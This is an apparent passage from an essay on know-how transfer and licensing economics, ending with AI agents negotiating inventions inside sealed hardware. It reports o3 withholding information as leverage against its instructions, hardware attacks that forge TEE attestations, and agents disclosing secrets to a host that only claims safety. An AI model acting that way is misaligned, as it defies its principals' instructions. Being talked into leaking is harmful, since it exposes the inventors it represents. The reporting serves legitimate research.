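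Some models also cooperate when they have no reason to expect anything back. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models with either a fixed partner or one that changed between rounds. With changing partners, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time on average, while several models exceeded 80 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 12 models with people, whose cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas range from 20 to 50 per cent. Every model was either well above that range or never cooperated.

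The newer models in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026) seem to behave more as game theory predicts. All six defected in one-off dilemmas. Repeating the game gave them a reason to cooperate, but they did so much less when their co-players varied. Contracts and third parties that acted for the players worked better than repetition.

Information about how agents have treated others can replace repeated dealings with the same partner. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which one agent can accept a loss to give another a larger gain, and no two agents meet twice. They proved that if the game has no known end and everyone hears how agents have behaved, giving can continue when the discount factor is at least the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. This matches the threshold for trading know-how, where the giver loses ΔR and the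 recipient gains R.

When Zhu and colleagues let agents post public messages about how others had treated them, the agents gave more, and persistent defectors gradually lost their partners. Reasoning models responded most to incentives, giving when a good reputation would benefit them and withholding when it wouldn't. Without the messages, a self-interested agent should never give. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never did, but GPT-4o Mini gave 36 per cent of the time.

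### Agents that bargain over free information

Most of these games leave out an important feature of know-how: the giver keeps what it gives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) includes it. Ten copies of the same model worked in a group for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. To finish a task, an agent needed four particular pieces, and other agents usually held most of them. Sending a copy of a piece cost nothing, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

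The agents therefore had every reason to share without conditions. With perfect play, a group could finish about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which software automatically requested the pieces agents needed, or sent the pieces agents requested. The table gives finished tasks as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
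| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks, reaching 95 per cent when software did the sharing, but it did badly when it had to decide whether to share. In its private reasoning, it described information as a bargaining chip and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. About 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. This behaviour went against the instructions and left the whole group worse off, though it might have made sense for an agent that cared only about its own revenue.

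The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the normal game, so it may have scored low with automatic requests because it couldn't cope with so many, rather than because it was unwilling to help.

Promises of later favours had little effect in a more realistic setting. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that represented two employees who both wanted to avoid the same work ticket. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other agent a favour, such as a code review or a vague promise to return the help. Few made the offer conditional on the other agent taking the ticket, and the other agent gave the offer as a reason for accepting the ticket in only one run.

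When Yadav and colleagues immediately paid agents $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared, o3's output rose from 17 to about 49 per cent of the maximum. Telling agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks at once raised it to only about 31 per cent. For GPT-5-mini, however, the instructions helped more than the payments.

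## Selling a technology to a rival

The steelmakers who traded know-how informally could repay one another in kind because each had something to teach. A leader whose rival has nothing useful to teach has to charge money instead. The price has to cover both the cost of transferring the technology and the leader's losses from facing a stronger competitor.

### What a licence has to cost

Suppose two firms sell the same product in Cournot competition, which means that each chooses its output without knowing the other's choice, and the price then settles at the level where customers buy everything. The price is P = 10 − Q, where Q is the firms' combined output. The leader's cost per unit is zero, and the rival's is x.

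The leader earns most by making (10 − q₂)/2 units when the rival makes q₂, and the rival earns most by making (10 − x − q₁)/2 units when the leader makes q₁. Both conditions hold only when the leader makes (10 + x)/3 units and the rival makes (10 − 2x)/3. Each firm's profit per unit then equals the number of units it makes, so its total profit is the square of its output.

If the leader licenses its technology for a fixed fee and the transfer itself costs nothing, the rival's cost falls from x to 0 and each firm earns 11.11 before the fee. Their joint profit changes from (200 − 20x + 5x²)/9 to 200/9, which is an increase only if x is below 4.

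| Rival's unit cost (x) | Leader's profit without a licence | Rival's profit without a licence | Leader's loss from a free gift | Most the rival would pay | Fixed fees that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.44 | 7.11 | 2.33 | 4.00 | 2.33 to 4.00 |
| 2 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 4.89 | 7.11 | 4.89 to 7.11 |
| 3 | 18.78 | 1.78 | 7.67 | 9.33 | 7.67 to 9.33 |
| 4 | 21.78 | 0.44 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 10.67, with no gain to either |
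| 4.5 | 23.36 | 0.11 | 12.25 | 11.00 | none |

At x = 1, the leader's profit falls from 13.44 to 11.11 and the rival's rises from 7.11 to 11.11. Giving the technology away would cost the leader 2.33, but if the rival pays a fee of 3, the leader ends up with 14.11 and the rival with 8.11, so both are better off.

At x = 4.5, the leader is close to being a monopolist. A licence would lower the price from 4.83 to 3.33, and the leader would lose more than the rival gained. The licence would still produce a net gain overall, because customers would gain about 8.9 while the two firms together lost 1.25. But the customers aren't part of the deal and can't pay for it.

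Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, found a similar pattern in a more general model of two competitors. Firms don't license major innovations for a fixed fee, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. In the example, x measures the size of the innovation if both firms had a unit cost of x before the leader found a way to produce at zero cost.

Katz and Shapiro also found that some licences would harm society as well as the firms. This can happen in the example if the licence covers only part of the technology. Cutting the rival's cost from 4.5 to 4 moves production from the leader to a firm that is still much less efficient. Together the firms lose 1.25, and the customers gain only about 0.9.

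The leader can do better by charging a royalty, a payment for each unit the rival makes. Suppose it charges 4.4 per unit when x = 4.5. The rival's cost per unit, including the royalty, falls only from 4.5 to 4.4, so the rival hardly expands its output. The rival's profit rises from 0.11 to 0.16 and the leader's from 23.36 to 24.80, whereas no fixed fee could raise both profits in this case.

The economists Morton Kamien and Yair Tauman showed in 1986 that an inventor from outside the industry earns more from a fixed fee than from a royalty. Later research found that an inventor that competes with its licensee usually earns more from a royalty, because the royalty discourages the licensee from producing more. Customers gain almost nothing under the royalty, since the price falls only from 4.83 to 4.80. A royalty also requires the inventor to track the licensee's output and collect payments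 for years.

### Helping one rival to get rid of others

In the example, a gift always costs the leader money. Creane and Konishi show in *The Unilateral Incentives for Technology Transfers* that this is true for any fixed number of firms, but not when firms can leave the market. A gift to one rival makes that rival expand, which pushes the price down. The weakest firms then leave because they can no longer cover their fixed costs, and the price goes back up. If it ends up higher than it started, the leader gains from the gift. Creane and Konishi call this "predation by proxy".

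In their example, the price is 1 − Q and each firm that stays in business pays a fixed cost of 0.0001. The leader's unit cost is 0.42, and 19 rivals have a unit cost of 0.6. The price is just over 0.61, so the rivals barely cover their fixed cost. If the leader gives its whole technology to one rival, the other 18 leave and the price rises slightly. One more firm could only break even, and the model assumes that such a firm leaves. The table shows how the leader's profit changes in this case and three others.

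| Leader's unit cost | Number of rivals | Cut in one rival's unit cost | Change in leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 19 | 0.18 (full transfer) | +3% |
| 0.41 | 19 | 0.19 (full transfer) | −3% |
| 0.41 | 19 | 0.17 (partial transfer) | +3% |
| 0.42 | 3 | 0.18 (full transfer) | −26% |

The gift has to be large enough to drive the other firms out but small enough that the recipient doesn't become too strong. A leader with a cost of 0.41 loses if it gives away all its technology but gains if it holds a little back. With only three rivals, each earns a comfortable profit before the transfer. The leader can still drive out two of them, but the price doesn't rise enough to offset the stronger competition from the third.

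Creane and Konishi prove that if the rivals all have the same costs and enter freely until one more firm could not make a profit, a leader that can drive some out always gains by doing so, and gains most by driving out as many as it can. Customers then pay more, but total welfare rises because the remaining firms produce more cheaply and the industry pays fewer fixed costs.

Creane and Konishi wanted to explain why Toyota began making cars with its rival General Motors (GM) in 1984, at a plant in Fremont, California. GM supplied the plant and Toyota ran it, which let GM's staff learn the methods that had made Toyota efficient. Toyota didn't need a partner to build cars in America, since Honda and Nissan already had their own plants there. By 2006, GM's North American plants needed 22.15 hours of labour to assemble a vehicle and Toyota's needed 22.05, though how much of GM's efficiency came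 from Toyota is still disputed.

Ford and Chrysler were among the loudest opponents of the joint plant, which makes sense if they feared a stronger GM. But both went on making cars, so the case isn't good evidence that such gifts drive rivals out of the market. Toyota also got the use of GM's plant, so the transfer may not have been much of a gift.

A leader may also share technology to intimidate the recipient. In Cournot competition, a firm produces less if it believes its rival has low costs. A firm can therefore gain by revealing how good its technology is, although the rival may then copy it. *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2023) studies this trade-off in a market without intellectual property rights and finds that usually at most one of two competitors shares.

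### Buying an idea without seeing it

These models leave out the problem that a buyer can't value an idea before seeing it and needn't pay for it afterwards. Arrow suggested that a buyer might instead base its offer on what similar ideas have been worth in the past.

But paying the average discourages owners of the best processes from selling. Suppose half the processes on offer would save a buyer 10 and the other half would save nothing, so the buyer offers 5. An owner that can earn 6 by using a good process itself won't sell at that price. Only the worthless processes are left for sale, and a buyer that realises this won't offer anything.

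Patents are the best-known remedy. The inventor can explain a patented idea and sue anyone who uses it without permission. Arrow doubted that the law could ever cover every use of an idea. For example, if an inventor discovers that a metal resists high heat, another inventor may decide to test chemically related metals. The second inventor is also using the discovery, but only a very complex patent could make them pay for it.

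A patent application also tells competitors how the invention works. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) found that when legal protection is weak, competitors don't imitate small inventions, and inventors protect large ones mainly by keeping them secret. The most valuable technologies may therefore be the hardest to sell.

The seller can instead ask the buyer to sign a non-disclosure agreement, promising not to use or pass on what it hears. But *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the seller has to notice a breach, prove it and pay for a lawsuit. Proof is especially difficult if the buyer could plausibly have had the same idea. The paper cites a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups looking for investors, which found that many deals don't happen, possibly because the founders fear imitation. It proposes letting AI agents negotiate inside sealed hardware.

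Sellers often waive the confidentiality agreements that would let them sue a buyer for using a disclosed idea without permission. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting skeptical buyers*, explain that this persuades more buyers to listen, because a buyer that doubts the idea is any good has little reason to risk a lawsuit to hear it.

### Revealing part of the idea

A seller can also reveal part of an idea to show that the rest is worth buying. In the model in *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), two buyers see the same sample. They can use it without paying, but they compete to buy the rest. The sample proves that the seller has at least that much know-how, because it can't reveal what it doesn't have. But a seller that has already revealed everything could still pretend to have more, so the seller also has to put some of its own money at risk.

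Suppose two sellers have each revealed enough to give a buyer a 30 per cent chance of developing a successful product. The first seller has more know-how, which would raise the chance to 80 per cent, while the second has no more to share. The buyer offers each a contract that pays the seller 6 if the product succeeds but makes the seller pay 3 if it fails. The first seller can expect 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.2, so it signs. The second can expect 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.3, so it refuses. Without the penalty for failure, the second seller could expect 1.8 and would sign too.

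In Anton and Yao's model, sellers with less money to put at risk have to reveal more of the idea, which leaves them with less to sell. An inventor who has spent everything on research may therefore get a poor price. Anton and Yao suggest that inventors could avoid this by stopping development earlier, or by finding a financial backer before approaching buyers.

### Paying in stages

The two sides can also exchange the technology and the money in stages. Suppose a process comes in ten parts, each worth 1 to the buyer, and the buyer pays 0.8 after receiving each part. If the buyer stops paying, it gets one part for free and the seller withholds the remaining parts.

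The buyer still has a reason not to pay for the last part, and by backward induction this also undermines the earlier payments. A deposit of 0.8 is enough to remove that reason, whereas the deposit would have to be 8 if the seller handed over everything at once. Staged payment works less well if some parts are more important than others. If the third drawing reveals the whole process, the buyer can stop paying at that point.

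Royalties also spread payment over time. Gordanier and Miao (2009), in *Sequential Innovation and the Duration of Technology Licensing*, modeled an inventor that may later improve its technology and can't fully take back what it has already licensed. They found that the inventor may do best to offer a licence that expires before the patent. Royalties can help with the time-consistency problem, in which the inventor will later want to abandon the plan that is best for it today. The model suggests that royalties should be more common in industries with frequent improvements.

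### Threatening to tell a competitor

An inventor with no patent and little money may still get paid after revealing the whole idea to a buyer. *Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) found that such an inventor can expect a sizable share of the invention's value. The buyer pays because the inventor could otherwise sell the idea to a competitor.

Suppose firm A would earn 100 from an invention if no other firm had it, but A and its competitor B would earn only 30 each if both had it. Once the inventor has explained the invention to A, A could use it without paying. But the inventor could then sell the idea to B for as much as 30 of B's later profits, which would cost A 70. A therefore does better to offer the inventor 35, payable at the end of the year if A is still the only firm with the invention. Since the inventor would lose this 35 by selling to B for at most 30, the inventor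 keeps the secret, and A is left with 65.

A should not pay the 35 in advance, because the inventor could then sell the idea to B as well. The inventor's threat also depends on B being able to profit from the idea. If competition between A and B would reduce both their profits to zero, B would pay nothing for it, and the inventor would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

The leader in the licensing example is in a weaker position than this inventor because it sells the product itself, so telling a second rival would also reduce its own profit.

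An inventor with only one possible buyer can't threaten to sell to a rival. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, an eighteenth-century English clockmaker who invented a clock for finding longitude at sea. After Harrison revealed it, the officials in charge of the reward kept changing its conditions. It took forty years and the help of King George III for Harrison to be paid.

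### Paying with access to a market

A buyer can also offer something other than money. Under its joint-venture rules, China in effect traded access to its market for the know-how of many foreign companies.

A government can make deals that a company can't. In the licensing example with x = 4.5, the leader would lose 12.25 and the rival could pay at most 11. But the rival and its customers together would gain almost 20. If they are all in the same country, their government could offer the leader access to another market worth, say, 14, and both the leader and the country could gain.

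The government can also benefit from competition among foreign companies. Suppose two foreign carmakers can each enter a market worth 5 in total by sharing their technology. If either does, this creates a local competitor that costs each carmaker 3 in other markets. If only one enters, it gains 2 and the other loses 3. If both enter, they split the market and each loses 0.5. Each does better by entering, whatever the other does, so both enter. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it helps explain how critics can describe a transfer as forced even though the company agreed to it.

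The Office of the US Trade Representative has been one of the main critics of China for making technology transfer a condition of market access, official approvals or other advantages. The office reported in its 2018 findings that China had promised at least eight times since 2010 to stop requiring technology transfer for market access. China made a similar commitment in its 2020 trade agreement with the United States.

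USTR credits American tariffs with getting China to pass laws against forced transfer and drop joint-venture requirements in some industries. If that is right, the tariffs achieved more than the earlier promises had, though USTR is judging its own policy. But USTR also said in May 2026, according to New Kerala, that American companies were still under pressure to share technology. Such pressure is hard to prove if an official only hints at it and the company doesn't want to complain.

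Some defenders of the practice say it is a normal part of economic development. *Transfer and Transition* (Kentikelenis, 2024) argues that most of today's industrialised countries made similar demands when they were less developed. Others dispute how much of the transfer is forced. Rouse's *Crops and weeds together make a scraggy field* argues that the American findings misread how China's rules work in practice, and that more and more deals involve private companies with purely commercial motives. These arguments don't settle whether foreign companies get a fair price, and a demand that is historically normal can still leave them worse off as a group.

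The best evidence on what China gained comes from its car industry. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) compares the strengths of Chinese cars with those of their makers' foreign partners. If a foreign partner's cars were especially good in one respect, the Chinese partner's own models tended to improve in the same respect. Some of the know-how spread through workers who changed employers and through suppliers that served both companies.

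But these ownership ties explain only 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the affiliated Chinese models between 2001 and 2014, relative to Chinese models without a foreign partner. An earlier version, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), estimated that the policy raised the profits of affiliated models by about 1 to 3.5 per cent between 2007 and 2014, compared with unrestricted foreign investment. So at least in this industry, the joint-venture rule seems to have mattered less than either side has argued. The comparison doesn't capture know-how that spread equally to all Chinese carmakers, though, and other industries may have gained more.

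Europe is now considering similar demands on Chinese companies. Dechert's *The Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to set conditions on foreign investments of more than €100 million in batteries, solar panels, electric vehicles and critical raw materials. It would apply to investors from countries with more than 40 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity in the industry, in practice mostly China. The law firm McDermott says investors would have to meet at least four of six conditions. One is to own no more than 49 per cent of the European company, and another is to form a joint venture in which European partners take part in technology transfer.

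In April 2026, China's commerce ministry asked the EU to remove the technology transfer requirements, among others, according to MLex (2026). VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc cảnh báo châu Âu về dự luật* reports that the ministry appealed to the principles of voluntary trade and fair competition. The United States had made much the same argument to China when it asked that companies be free to negotiate transfers themselves.

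The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal. Euronews' *European Parliament's report tightens investment conditions in the EU* (2026) reports that the members of Parliament responsible for it want to go further and close the market to Chinese investment in industries that China dominates. Europe could then no longer offer market access in those industries in exchange for Chinese know-how.

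## AI agents that disclose inventions inside sealed hardware

The disclosure problem would largely disappear if buyers could study an idea and then forget it unless they paid. A computer program, unlike a person, can do this by deleting what it has read. Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose that the buyer and the seller each send an AI agent to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), sealed hardware where, in principle, not even the computer's owner can see what a program is doing.

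A TEE can also issue an attestation, a certificate that shows which program it is running, so each side can check the program before sharing anything with it. Chip makers already sell such hardware. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which Nvidia's version slowed an AI model by no more than 7 per cent.

### From disclosure to payment

Suppose an inventor has a process worth 100 to a buyer. Both sides first decide whether to use the trusted execution environment (TEE). If either refuses, they negotiate in the ordinary way, and the inventor reveals nothing. If both agree, the buyer gives its agent a budget and the inventor gives its agent the full description of the process.

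Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the process to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the program releases the process to the buyer and the money to the seller at the same time. If either agent ends the talks or time runs out, the program deletes everything, and the buyer learns only that there was no deal. The seller's agent has no reason to withhold anything, because the buyer can't use what its agent sees without paying, and a fuller disclosure supports a higher price.

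The price depends on what each side could get without a deal. Let α₀ be the fraction of the invention's value that the seller could realise alone. Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction for two equally skilled bargainers, in which each gets what it would have had anyway plus half of what the deal adds. The seller's share of the value is then

α₀ + (1 − α₀)/2 = (1 + α₀)/2

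With α₀ = 0.4, the inventor could earn 40 alone. The deal adds 60, which the two sides split equally, so the inventor's share is 0.7, the price is 70, and the buyer keeps 30. Without the TEE, the inventor would get 40 and the buyer nothing.

The buyer could try to pay less by giving its agent a budget of only 45. The inventor would still prefer 45 to 40, so this works like Schelling's negotiator with limited powers. But the buyer would lose any deal with an inventor who could earn more than 45 alone. Stephenson and colleagues add that the inventor's agent could respond by revealing less of the invention, or the two sides could agree to inspect the budget first.

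Sellers can already prove some claims about a secret without a TEE by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a buyer that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. But the buyer has to know which statements to ask about. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, a buyer gets proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, pays for what it thinks is a forklift and receives an elephant. An agent that sees the whole invention can work out what else it needs to know.

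### When the agents make mistakes

AI agents may misjudge what an invention is worth or offer the wrong price. The proposal guards against these errors with a budget that limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay and a threshold below which the seller's agent rejects any offer.

Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's share of that value is 0.7. Without errors, the buyer makes an average profit of 15. Now suppose the buyer's agent misses the right price by a random amount, too low as often as too high. The seller's agent rejects every low offer, so half the deals fail and the buyer's average profit falls to about 7.5, even if the errors are tiny. If the errors range up to 30 in either direction, overpayments reduce the average profit to zero. Limiting the agent's budget to 70, the right price for the most valuable invention, lets the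 buyer break even with errors of up to about 36.

The safeguards help more when the seller's share is smaller. With a share of 0.6, the budget raises the break-even error from 40 to 60. Stephenson and colleagues also consider errors of up to twice the seller's share, which would be 140 in the example. The buyer's average profit, as a fraction of the highest possible value, is then (6 − 11θ)/24, where θ is the seller's share. At θ = 0.7 the buyer would lose about 7 per negotiation and should not take part. The profit is positive only if θ is below 6/11, so the claim that the mechanism tolerates very large errors holds only for inventors who could realise less than 6/11 of the invention's value alone.

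Small errors are easier to deal with. If the agent is never off by more than 2, the buyer can tell it to aim 2 too high. The seller's agent then accepts every offer, and the buyer's average profit is about 13 instead of 7.

Errors by the seller's agent matter less in the model. The agent may fail to explain part of the invention and get a lower price, but it can't give the invention away. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that agents may make larger errors with more complex inventions, which would reduce the gains from trade.

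### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

An invention may be valuable enough to tempt the company that runs the TEE to steal it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that any k of them could together reconstruct it, but fewer than k would learn nothing.

Suppose k providers conspire to steal an invention worth ω and share the proceeds equally. Each provider's breach has an independent probability p of coming to light. The chance that none does is (1 − p)^k, and each conspirator then gains ω/k. Otherwise each pays a penalty C, mostly in lost customers. The theft doesn't pay if

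(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^k] × C

Solving for ω gives the most valuable invention that the arrangement can protect:

ω ≤ k[1 − (1 − p)^k]C/(1 − p)^k

Stephenson and colleagues give the same limit, but it doesn't follow from the inequality in their main text. That inequality uses p^k, the probability that all k breaches are discovered, but deriving the limit requires the probability that at least one is discovered.

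They estimate C at about $7.5 billion. This assumes that five providers split a market with annual revenue of $15 billion and a 25 per cent profit margin, and that a provider caught stealing loses all its future profits from TEEs. The table shows the resulting limits.

| Providers needed to steal the secret (k) | p = 0.5% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 million | $395 million | $1.9 billion |
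| 3 | $341 million | $3.7 billion | $21 billion |
| 5 | $952 million | $11 billion | $77 billion |

When p is small, the limit is roughly k²pC, so going from one provider to three raises it about ninefold. A larger conspiracy is more likely to be discovered and leaves less for each member. However, if the agents need all five providers to read the secret, a breakdown at any one of them stops the negotiation.

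Stephenson and colleagues arrive at about $1 billion for three providers and p = 0.5 per cent, three times the figure in the table, because they assume that conspiracies become disproportionately easier to detect as they grow. This assumption is plausible, but they also assume the value of p and take C from a market forecast, so the dollar figures are only illustrative.

An inventor whose secret is worth more than the limit can reveal part of it. Suppose the invention is worth $1 billion, the limit is $341 million and α₀ is 0.4. The inventor sells the protected part for $239 million and earns $264 million by using the rest alone, for a total of about $502 million instead of the $400 million it would earn by revealing nothing. This works only if the invention can be split into parts that are useful separately, which may not be possible with a single chemical formula.

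Some of the paper's authors work for companies that may benefit from this technology. The paper lists affiliations with Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain companies; Teleport and Flashbots, which develop blockchain technology; and Nous Research, an AI company. The other affiliations are Caltech and the University of Chicago's business school.

### Attacks on the hardware

The security limit assumes that the thief is a provider with a business to lose. A buyer that owns the machine, or a technician with a key to the server room, has much less to lose. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks on TEEs, disclosed in 2025, that someone with physical access to the computer can carry out. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) disclosed another such attack, which can forge attestations on TDX, Intel's current TEE technology for cloud computing.

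A forged attestation is especially dangerous for an inventor, who could check it, find nothing wrong and send the invention to a machine that the buyer can read. The attack needs a device that costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. No simple software update can fix the weakness, and Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

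Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestations of an early generation of AMD processors. An attacker may also be able to redirect the inventor's connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research in which a user verified a genuine server but sent the data to a compromised one, because the certificate verifies the software but not the machine's location.

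*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that a genuine attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A mistake in the negotiation program could therefore leak an invention even if the hardware is sound. Users must also trust the chip maker, which could be a problem if the buyer is the chip maker's government.

The two sides can reduce the physical risk by using a guarded data centre that neither controls. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding a "proof of cloud", evidence that the machine is there. But attacks that leave no trace also weaken the argument from penalties. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, the limit for three providers falls from $341 million to about $34 million.

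Stephenson and colleagues gave Intel's SGX as their example of a TEE. Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server chips and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel didn't give security as the reason.

### Do agents disclose more when they are safe?

In the model, the seller's agent reveals everything once it is inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). But a language model works the same way on any computer and can't sense where it is running, so it has to rely on information from its instructions and tools.

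In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how this affects disclosure, with funding from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ten models each played the seller's agent for ten inventions. Every agent received a summary of the TEE proposal and a message from the buyer's agent asking for full technical details. A separate model then scored the agent's reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed every detail).

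The experiment had four conditions. Some agents were told that they were not in a TEE and that their messages might leak. Others were told that they were in one. The rest were told the same and also had to check an attestation, which passed in one condition and failed in the other. Bottazzi and Park ran each case five times, for 2,000 runs in all. They simulated the attestations, and no agent ran in a TEE. The table gives the average scores for all ten models and for six of them.

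| Model | Told it was not in a TEE | Told it was in a TEE | Told so, attestation passed | Told so, attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
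| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

A failed attestation reduced disclosure in every model. A passing attestation increased disclosure in seven models and reduced it in three, so the average barely changed. The unsupported claim of safety had a larger average effect than the passing attestation, which suggests that a dishonest host could get secrets out of some agents by assuring them they were safe. GPT-5.2 revealed more after a failed attestation than Claude Opus 4.6 did in any condition.

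GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash unexpectedly scored lower after a passing attestation. At least half of their replies in that condition scored zero, so having to use the checking tool may have disrupted their answers, whatever the result of the check. Low scores also don't always show distrust, because the instructions told agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, and an agent might sensibly save some details for its second message.

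The inventor can leave the security check to ordinary software instead of the agent. As Schlegel and Sun note, users can verify an attestation before they provide any sensitive data, and software can do this reliably. An agent's gullibility would then matter less, but excessive caution would still be a problem, because a buyer's agent can't value an invention if the seller's agent keeps three quarters of it secret.

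Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried the idea in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move in secret. They expected AI players to form more alliances if the game deleted any talks that ended without a pact. Instead, the players exchanged fewer messages, played more selfishly and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspect the players didn't recognise that their talks were safe. Deletion may instead have removed useful memories. Players who remember a friendly conversation may cooperate later even if it produced no pact, and those who remember a broken promise can punish it.

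### Markets where buyers forget

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tests buyers that forget what they don't buy, but without sealed hardware. It simulates a market for passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with passages and prices. The buyer's agent read the passages and paid for the ones it wanted, and the simulation's rules made it forget the others.

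In one test, the agent chose among three passages, only one of which was sure to answer the question. GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only that passage about 17 and 18 per cent more often, respectively, when they could read the text before buying than when they saw only the titles. GPT-3.5 improved by about 5 per cent. These models are now old and made some basic mistakes. GPT-3.5 often paid for two versions of the same passage, and Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages even when they were the best choice.

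A seller keeps some advantage even when the buyer can read the information before buying it. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. One fact would raise the buyer's estimate to 40 per cent, and a second would then lower it to 20. If the seller's reward depends on how valuable the information looks to the buyer, the seller does better to show only the first fact. An inventor's agent could similarly present a battery's excellent range and leave out its tendency to catch fire.

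Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that the buyer's agent should be able to buy further information before it decides. It could also buy information about whether that further information is worth buying, and so on to a fixed depth. The agent also has to remember what it buys. Suppose it learns that a raw bean is poisonous and then that boiling removes the poison. If it uses the fact about boiling only to decide whether to buy the fact about poison, and then forgets about boiling, it will avoid beans altogether. They prove that a buyer that doesn't yet know what sellers will offer would prefer this procedure to any other that uses only the information it has bought. In a TEE, the buyer could let in a third agent and pay it to look for flaws in the invention.

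Forgetting can also make an agent more trustworthy. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) describes an investment bot that offers a free trial. A bot with perfect memory behaves well during the trial and then steals the customer's money, so a customer who foresees this won't sign up. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it has reason to stay honest, because trying to steal during the trial would expose it before there is any money to take. The customer can then trust the bot, and both do better.

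A seller may earn more if it forgets what its customers bought. In an example from Schlegel and Sun, a customer would pay up to the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 10, for a product on each of two days. A seller that remembers the first day raises its price if the customer buys. The customer foresees this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the seller earns an average of 4.5 over the two days. If the customer can see that the seller forgets the first day, the seller can charge 5 on both days and earn an average of 5 in total.

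Forgetting could also help an inventor sell exclusive rights. An AI seller could delete its only copy of the idea and prove to the buyer that it had done so, which would show that it could no longer sell the idea to the buyer's competitors, whereas a human inventor would still remember it.

### What deletion can't undo

If the talks fail and the buyer launches a similar process two years later, the inventor can't easily find out whether the buyer's engineers discovered it independently or the TEE leaked, because the program has deleted the record of what the buyer's agent saw. For the same reason, an innocent buyer can't easily prove its innocence. Both could protect themselves by depositing dated, encrypted copies of their research before the talks, though this wouldn't settle a case in which the buyer had the idea after the talks.

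Sometimes the news that an invention exists is valuable by itself. For example, learning that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival atomic bomb programmes avoid dead ends. Stephenson and colleagues use this example as an objection to zero-knowledge proofs, but the objection also applies to a TEE if the buyer knows what the inventor is selling.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a process worth 100 is possible, and that finding it would cost 20. Searching would lose 10 on average, so the buyer doesn't try. An inventor then offers to sell such a process, and the buyer raises its estimate to 50 per cent. Searching would now gain 30 on average. If the inventor could earn 40 alone, a deal adds only 30 to what the two could get separately, and the price falls from 70 to 55 before the inventor's agent has disclosed anything.

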